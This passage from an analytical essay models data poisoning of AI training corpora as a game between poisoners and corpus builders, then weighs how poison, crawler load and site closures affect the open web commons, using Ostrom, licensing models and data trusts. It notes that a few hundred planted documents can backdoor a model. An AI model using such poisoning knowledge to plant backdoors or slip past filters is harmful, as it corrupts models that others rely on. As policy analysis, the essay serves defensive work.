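The simplest models have one poisoner, or many identical ones, but real poisoners have very different costs and aims. Dalvi and colleagues listed games with several adversaries as an open problem in 2004. In the worked example, differences among poisoners can stop the cycle. Suppose 10% of potential poisoners are propagandists whose cost of publishing is only 1, so they profit even against constant filtering. They always publish, so filtering is always worthwhile (0.1 × 16 = 1.6, more than its cost of 1). Constant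 filtering then deters every poisoner whose cost is above 2. The most determined group keeps poisoning at a steady level, much as has happened with email spam.

The models also assume that both sides know the payoffs. Nobody has measured what a backdoor is worth to a poisoner or what it costs a builder, and a wrong guess can greatly increase the builder's losses. Suppose the builder announces that it will filter 76% of the time because it believes that poisoning costs the poisoner 4, when the true cost is 3. Poisoners will publish every time, and the builder's average cost will be 8.6 instead of 0.76. Filtering all the time would have deterred them at a cost of 1. A builder with poor information should therefore filter more often than the formula gives.

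Some people value poisoning even when it fails. A protester may care most about the gesture, and a marketer's page may earn money from human readers whether or not a model learns from it. If the act itself is worth g, the poisoner's gain from publishing becomes

b(1 − qs) + g − c.

When g is larger than c, publishing is worthwhile even if the filter catches everything. In the example, a g of 3 would be enough to make the poisoner publish constantly, because it cuts the poisoner's effective cost from 4 to 1. Filtering can still protect the model, but it won't deter the poisoner. This probably describes Poison Fountain and much marketing.

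Finally, the game models assume that builders see the damage soon enough to respond. An AI model may be in use for months before anyone notices the damage, if anyone ever does. Adding a delay to the replicator equations makes the swings grow, because each side reacts to conditions that have already changed.

Damage that nobody notices causes a different problem. If builders see only a share n of the damage, they act as though poison costs them nd, and the rate of poisoning in the mixed equilibrium rises to

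p = f / (snd).

If builders noticed only a tenth of the damage (n = 0.1), poisoners in the example would publish 62.5% of the time instead of 6.25%, and the builder's true average loss would be 5.75 instead of 1.25. If builders noticed less than a sixteenth of the damage, they would see no reason to run the strict filter.

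## What the contest does to the data commons

The game models in the previous section include only the gains and losses of poisoners and corpus builders. Poison, filters and crawler blocks also affect the archivists, researchers and readers who use the same open web. How much of it remains available to them depends largely on how many website owners keep their pages open.

### How copying-proof data can still suffer damage

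Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that web data is a commons because the work and equipment behind it can run short. Someone has to host the pages, check them and record where they came from. The data itself is not used up by copying. A company that copies the bicycle guide leaves it unchanged, whereas each catch from a fishery leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

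Poisoning increases the amount of checking that public datasets need. Everyone who uses one must either screen it or accept the risk, including people who never trained a chatbot on anyone's work.

Crawlers use up server capacity. "Our content is free," wrote the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, "but our infrastructure is not" (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*). Wikimedia reported in April 2025 that crawlers were responsible for 65% of its most expensive traffic, and that bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It was struggling to serve human readers during busy periods.

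The commons also shrinks when people block crawlers or stop writing. Six months after ChatGPT came out, activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to get. Programmers probably posted less because ChatGPT was a quicker way to get answers, not as a protest. But a chatbot's answers are private, so they don't add to the public record.

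When honest sites block AI crawlers, planted pages make up a larger share of the data that remains. Suppose the web has 9,900 honest pages about a product and 100 planted ones, so the planted share is 1%. If half of the honest pages block crawlers, the planted share rises to about 2% with no further effort from the poisoner. This could help someone trying to change a model's answers about the product, though it matters little for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

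### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's rules

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Hardin (1968), gives the standard argument that shared resources end in ruin. Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner 1 and does 2 worth of damage, shared equally among ten herders, including the owner. The owner gains 0.8, but the group as a whole loses 1. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

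Crawling is even more one-sided, since a company that requests a million pages gets all of the text and pays none of the host's bill. Poisoning is closer to Hardin's account of pollution, in which the harm comes from putting something into the commons. A factory that dumps waste in a river bears only a small part of the damage, so dumping costs it less than treating the waste.

Hardin thought that private property could prevent overgrazing but not pollution, because nobody can easily fence air or water. He thought pollution needed laws or taxes that made cleaning up the cheaper choice. On the web, an owner who blocks crawlers similarly protects their own pages but raises the share of poison in the remaining data. Taxing poisoners would also be hard, because a corpus builder often can't identify them.

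Hardin later narrowed the claim. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* limits inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged commons". Critics who pointed out that many real commons have managers did much to prompt the change.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gathered much of the evidence. Garrido-Merchán explains that Hardin's pasture had no rules about who could use it, whereas the fisheries, forests and irrigation systems Ostrom studied usually belonged to a defined group that made its own rules. In one comparison, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a better record than government-run systems had. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish and where.

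Ostrom also found conditions in which Hardin's prediction held. In laboratory experiments, people who were anonymous and couldn't communicate overused a shared resource even more than theory predicted. Letting them talk reduced the overuse. Most website owners and crawler operators are strangers who never talk to one another.

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting commons tend to have. The open web has few of them in full:

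| Ostrom's condition | The open web |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what is shared and who may use it | Mostly missing: anyone can publish, and crawlers can give false names |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Half met: each site writes its own robots.txt, but crawlers owe nothing in return |
| Users help to make the rules | Partly met: anyone can join the IETF's discussions, but few small owners have the time |
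| Users can monitor one another | Partly met: server logs show visits, but outsiders can't see what enters a training set |
| Penalties start small and increase | Mostly missing: there is little between a block and a lawsuit |
| Disputes have a quick, cheap remedy | Missing |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Partly met: EU law backs opt-outs, but competition law can restrict group bargaining |
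| Small groups work within larger ones | Partly met: websites, hosting companies and standards bodies rarely act together |

Parts of the web do much better. Wikipedia has written rules, volunteers who watch for bad edits, and penalties that range from a warning to a permanent ban. These rules mostly apply to people who contribute to the encyclopedia and do much less to restrain companies that copy it.

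Some protesters treat poisoning as the missing penalty for companies that ignore refusals. By Ostrom's standards it is a bad penalty, because it doesn't start small, the users of the commons never agreed to it, and it harms builders who follow the rules as well as those who break them. Ostrom's group also found no community that relied on the "grim trigger", a strategy from game theory in which a single violation ends cooperation for good. A site owner who permanently blocks every crawler because one company ignored robots.txt is using a very similar strategy.

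### A toy model of closure

A simple model with invented numbers shows how closure could spread from one owner to another. Suppose all owners are alike, and each stays open while

a × k > h.

- k is the share of owners who are still open.
- a is what an owner gains from taking part in a full commons, such as links, visitors and useful tools built on everyone's pages.
- h is the harm the owner suffers from unlicensed use.

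The tipping point is k = h/a, where the two sides are equal. If a is 5 and h is 2, it is 0.4. When more than 40% of owners are open, being open is worthwhile, so closed owners reopen until all are open. When fewer than 40% are open, the remaining open owners close too. A fully open web and a fully closed one are both stable, because no owner gains by being the only one to change.

Poison makes the commons less useful, both directly and through the cost of screening. Other changes can raise or lower the tipping point too:

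| Situation | a | h | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Poison and screening reduce the benefit | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Crawlers overload websites, with no poison | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Poison, plus an opt-out that reduces the harm | 4 | 1.6 | 40% |

Suppose a scandal leads 55% of owners to close, leaving 45% open. Without poison, the benefit of being open is 5 × 0.45 = 2.25, which exceeds the harm of 2, so the web recovers. With poison, the benefit is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, which is less than the harm, so the remaining owners close too. Removing the poison afterwards wouldn't bring them back, because an owner gains little from reopening while everyone else is closed. More than 40% would have to reopen together for the benefit to exceed the harm.

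The model is too optimistic in one respect. In it, owners who close lose everything the commons offers, but in reality they can still read other people's pages and use free models trained on them. If only half of the benefit depends on staying open, the tipping point in the starting case rises from 40% to 80%. With poison, the benefit of staying open would at most equal the harm, and only if everyone else stayed open (0.5 × 4 = 2).

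But poison might also reduce h, the harm from unlicensed use, by frightening companies into paying for data. The tipping point would then rise only if a fell by a larger proportion than h. In the example, h would have to drop below 1.6 for poison to make the commons safer. There is little sign of this so far.

The drop in a from 5 to 4 is also probably larger than the effect poison has had to date, since so little of it has turned up in Common Crawl. Server load and distrust of AI companies seem much stronger reasons for closing.

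Real website owners also differ from one another, so the data commons is more likely to close subject by subject than all at once. Most websites that use Cloudflare still don't block AI training, but the large news sites in the "Consent in Crisis" audit had already restricted nearly half of their text by 2024. News could therefore become closed to AI training while hobby pages, marketing and propaganda stay open.

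### What published models predict

Several recent papers model the choice to share data in more detail. None includes poisoning, but adding it would change some of their results.

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher and an AI company that compete for the same users. The publisher first decides what fraction of its data to sell at a fixed price per unit. The AI company must accept the publisher's offer, and can then buy substitute data from outside experts, up to a fixed total. Each user wants one piece of information, and goes to the publisher only if the AI company doesn't have it.

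They find, surprisingly, that the publisher may pay the AI company to take its data. In their example, all the users are worth 1 to either side, a full set of expert data costs 0.32, and the publisher pays the AI company 0.1 per unit of data it shares. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company buys everything from experts and takes all the users. If the publisher shares 68% of its data, buying the remaining 32% from experts would cost the AI company as much as the extra users are worth, so it doesn't buy it. The publisher keeps 32% of the users, pays 0.068, and ends up with 0.252 instead of nothing. The AI company also earns more, 0.748 instead of 0.68.

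This bargain depends on the publisher supplying genuine data. Suppose the publisher could hand over worthless files that looked real, and the AI company had to accept them even though they filled its whole allowance and left no room for expert data. The publisher would pay 0.1 and keep every user, for a gain of 0.9. No real company would sign such a contract without the right to inspect and refuse the data. The risk of poison would therefore make a stranger's data less attractive than data from the company's own experts, and fewer publishers could make a deal.

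Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, look at many creators on one platform. Each creator decides how good to make their work and whether to let the platform's AI learn from it. The AI competes with them for attention, but the platform pays out a share of the AI's revenue to those who contribute, in proportion to the quality of what they share. A creator does best by sharing when the payout share is greater than

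own quality / (everyone's quality + e × quality shared by others),

where e measures how well the AI uses shared work. Large creators need a higher payout before they will share, because they have more of an audience to lose.

Suppose three creators have qualities of 5, 3 and 2, e is 1, and the platform pays out 35%. At first, the two smaller creators share because they need payouts of only 30% and 20%, while the largest needs 50% and holds back. Once the others have shared, the AI already has good material, so withholding work protects the largest creator less. That creator's threshold falls to 5 / (10 + 5), or 33%, so they share too.

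This cascade leads towards openness, while a cascade in the toy model can go either way. Keinan and Ben-Porat also show that, under some further assumptions about costs, even a small payout can be enough for all creators to share when there are many of them, but nobody shares if the platform pays nothing. On most of the open web, an owner whose main concern is competition from AI is likewise offered no payment for sharing.

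Poison could stop the cascade. If it halved the AI's ability to use shared work (e = 0.5), the largest creator's threshold would fall only to 40%, and they would withhold their work. The payout also relies on the platform measuring quality correctly. If the platform mistook plausible falsehoods for good work, it would pay poisoners to contribute.

### Paying creators can cost them their customers

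A payment scheme can also change what creators do for a living. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. The platform has two creators, one better than the other, and sets one price for their work and another for AI images. Creators have costs, and if one leaves, the platform loses that creator's data.

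When the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the weaker creator selling enough to stay, so it holds down the price of human work. When it must share AI revenue with creators, the weaker one will stay for that income alone. The platform can then raise the price of human work and steer buyers towards AI. Putting the values from one of their examples into their formulas gives these results:

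| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI images | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Stronger creator's income before costs | 0.037 | 0.090 |

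The AI is equally good and costs the same whether or not the platform pays for data. Both creators earn more when it pays, the weaker one about 15 times as much, but the weaker one no longer has any customers. Buyers as a group are worse off because human work costs more. Improvements in the AI take still more sales from the stronger creator only when the platform pays.

The result weakens if the AI takes a lot of effort to use, since some buyers then return to human work. It also depends on creators being able to withdraw their work when they leave. On the open web, they can't take back the copies that companies already have, so owners of ordinary websites lack the bargaining power that protects unpaid creators in this model.

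Poisoning might restore some of creators' bargaining power, because they could threaten to spoil future data as well as withhold it. But the payment scheme in Luo and colleagues' main model would also attract people with nothing useful to offer. The platform splits the creators' share of AI revenue equally, and Luo and colleagues find that a displaced creator can stay on even when their work adds very little to the AI. Someone who submitted poisoned data would collect the same payment unless the platform caught them.

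### Who bears the cost

Screening a corpus of a given size costs roughly the same for everyone, so it takes a larger share of a small project's budget. Suppose a model can check text for five cents per million tokens. Checking 10 trillion tokens would cost $500,000, which is a tenth of a $5 million research budget but a ten-thousandth of a $5 billion one. Open projects can save money by sharing a cleaned dataset.

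Noroozian and colleagues warn that convincing but inaccurate AI-written text is appearing on sites such as Wikipedia, and that small communities, including editors in minority languages, have very little capacity to check it. Volunteers also have to spend time checking for deliberately poisoned text.

When site owners block all crawlers because they can't tell who is crawling or why, researchers and archivists lose access too. This especially harms archives, because if a page changes or disappears before anyone saves it, the original is lost for good. A researcher in 2030 who wants to study how news coverage shifted during 2026 can't go back and collect pages that weren't crawled at the time.

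Large laboratories have more alternatives. They can license text, use private data, pay experts, generate synthetic text and reuse crawls from before the restrictions. Noroozian and colleagues fear that closure will therefore concentrate the ability to develop AI in a few companies that can afford to buy or commission data.

The licensing market so far gives some support to this fear. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 deals. Even if each is with a different owner, that is fewer than one for every 3,500 Cloudflare customers who have chosen to block AI crawlers. The sellers they name are mostly large, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Le Monde, Reddit and the German publisher Axel Springer. Local papers can take part in the market through a large owner. Gannett's agreement with the AI search company Perplexity, for example, covers USA Today and more than 200 local news outlets.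 The count doesn't measure how the money is divided, so it can't establish how concentrated the market is.

The laboratories would still lose something if the commons declined, because they train on web pages too. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, describe a slower problem, the "curse of precision". In their model, a good AI leads people to rely on it when they write, so their work becomes more alike and teaches the next AI less. The AI can get worse even if the company keeps buying fresh human work, so no laboratory could avoid the problem just by licensing more text of the same kind.

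### Collective licences

Collecting societies license many musicians' songs at once and divide the fees, which avoids the cost of a separate contract with each musician. The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, aims to do the same for websites.

Dai and colleagues give another reason to bargain as a group. In their model, strong individual rights fail even if contracts cost nothing, because an AI company with few rivals can pay creators too little to encourage good work. The most original creators lose most, since the company prefers data typical of what people produce. An intermediary that negotiates for everyone can get a better price and pay creators according to what their work adds. In theory, payments that combine a fixed sum with an amount based on creators' effort let the intermediary solve the problem fully.

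The theory assumes that the intermediary knows everyone's contribution and always acts in its members' interests. Poison makes the first assumption even less realistic. A real collective would need to inspect what its members submit, and some would join only for the fees. But it could expel a member who cheated, which nobody can do on the open web.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose AI agents that negotiate on behalf of individual creators, which might make small contracts affordable without a collective. They acknowledge that the agents could fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and want legal and technical supervision to prevent this.

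The terms of a licence matter as much as who negotiates it. Suppose owners in the toy model earn 1 from a licence only if they close their pages to everyone else. Closing then becomes more attractive, and the tipping point rises from 40% to (2 + 1) / 5, or 60%. If the same payment goes only to owners who keep their pages open, the tipping point falls to (2 − 1) / 5, or 20%. Exclusive deals may help individual publishers while making the commons more fragile. A collective that cared about the commons could require its members to stay open to archives and researchers.

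### Data trusts

A data trust puts a pool of data under a trustee who has a legal duty to the people it came from. A data cooperative is similar, but its members own and run it, much like a credit union. Garrido-Merchán treats both as ways to govern AI data without leaving that entirely to companies or the state.

Either one could meet several of Ostrom's conditions that the open web doesn't. It would know its members, let them vote on the rules, and warn them before expelling them. A poisoner would have to join under some identity and risk losing access. But a few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so membership alone wouldn't make the data safe. Builders might also check the data less carefully because they trusted the source.

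Trusts are most practical for data that already has a community behind it, such as recordings of a minority language or a specialist archive. A trust seems unlikely to replace a web crawl of billions of pages, since most of the pages' authors will never hear of the trust.

### Signed pages and exemptions for research

Publishers could attach a cryptographic signature to each page, so anyone could check who published it and whether it had changed since. This would help against tampered copies and expired domains, but a propaganda network could sign its articles as easily as a newspaper.

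Signatures could also exclude amateurs. If builders began dropping unsigned pages, the bicycle guide would disappear from training data because its author lacked signing software, while professional marketers would sign everything. Builders could avoid this by treating a signature as one piece of evidence and still accepting unsigned pages, especially on subjects where they have few other pages.

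Public-interest exemptions would protect archives and researchers more directly. The EU's exception for research organisations already does this in law, but a legal right to copy a page doesn't help a crawler if the server blocks all unrecognised visitors. To work in practice, an exemption would need a free way for researchers to identify themselves and someone to decide who qualifies. Small or unpopular projects would need protection from whoever made that decision.

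Owners would also need assurance that companies couldn't get the same pages through the exemption. Commercial developers have trained models on the image list that LAION compiled as a research organisation, which gives publishers a reason to block researchers too. An exemption would therefore probably have to limit what others may do with the copies, which is difficult for an archive like Common Crawl that gives its data to anyone. Common Crawl could offer recent pages only to people who agreed to respect the owners' opt-outs, but that would make it less open.
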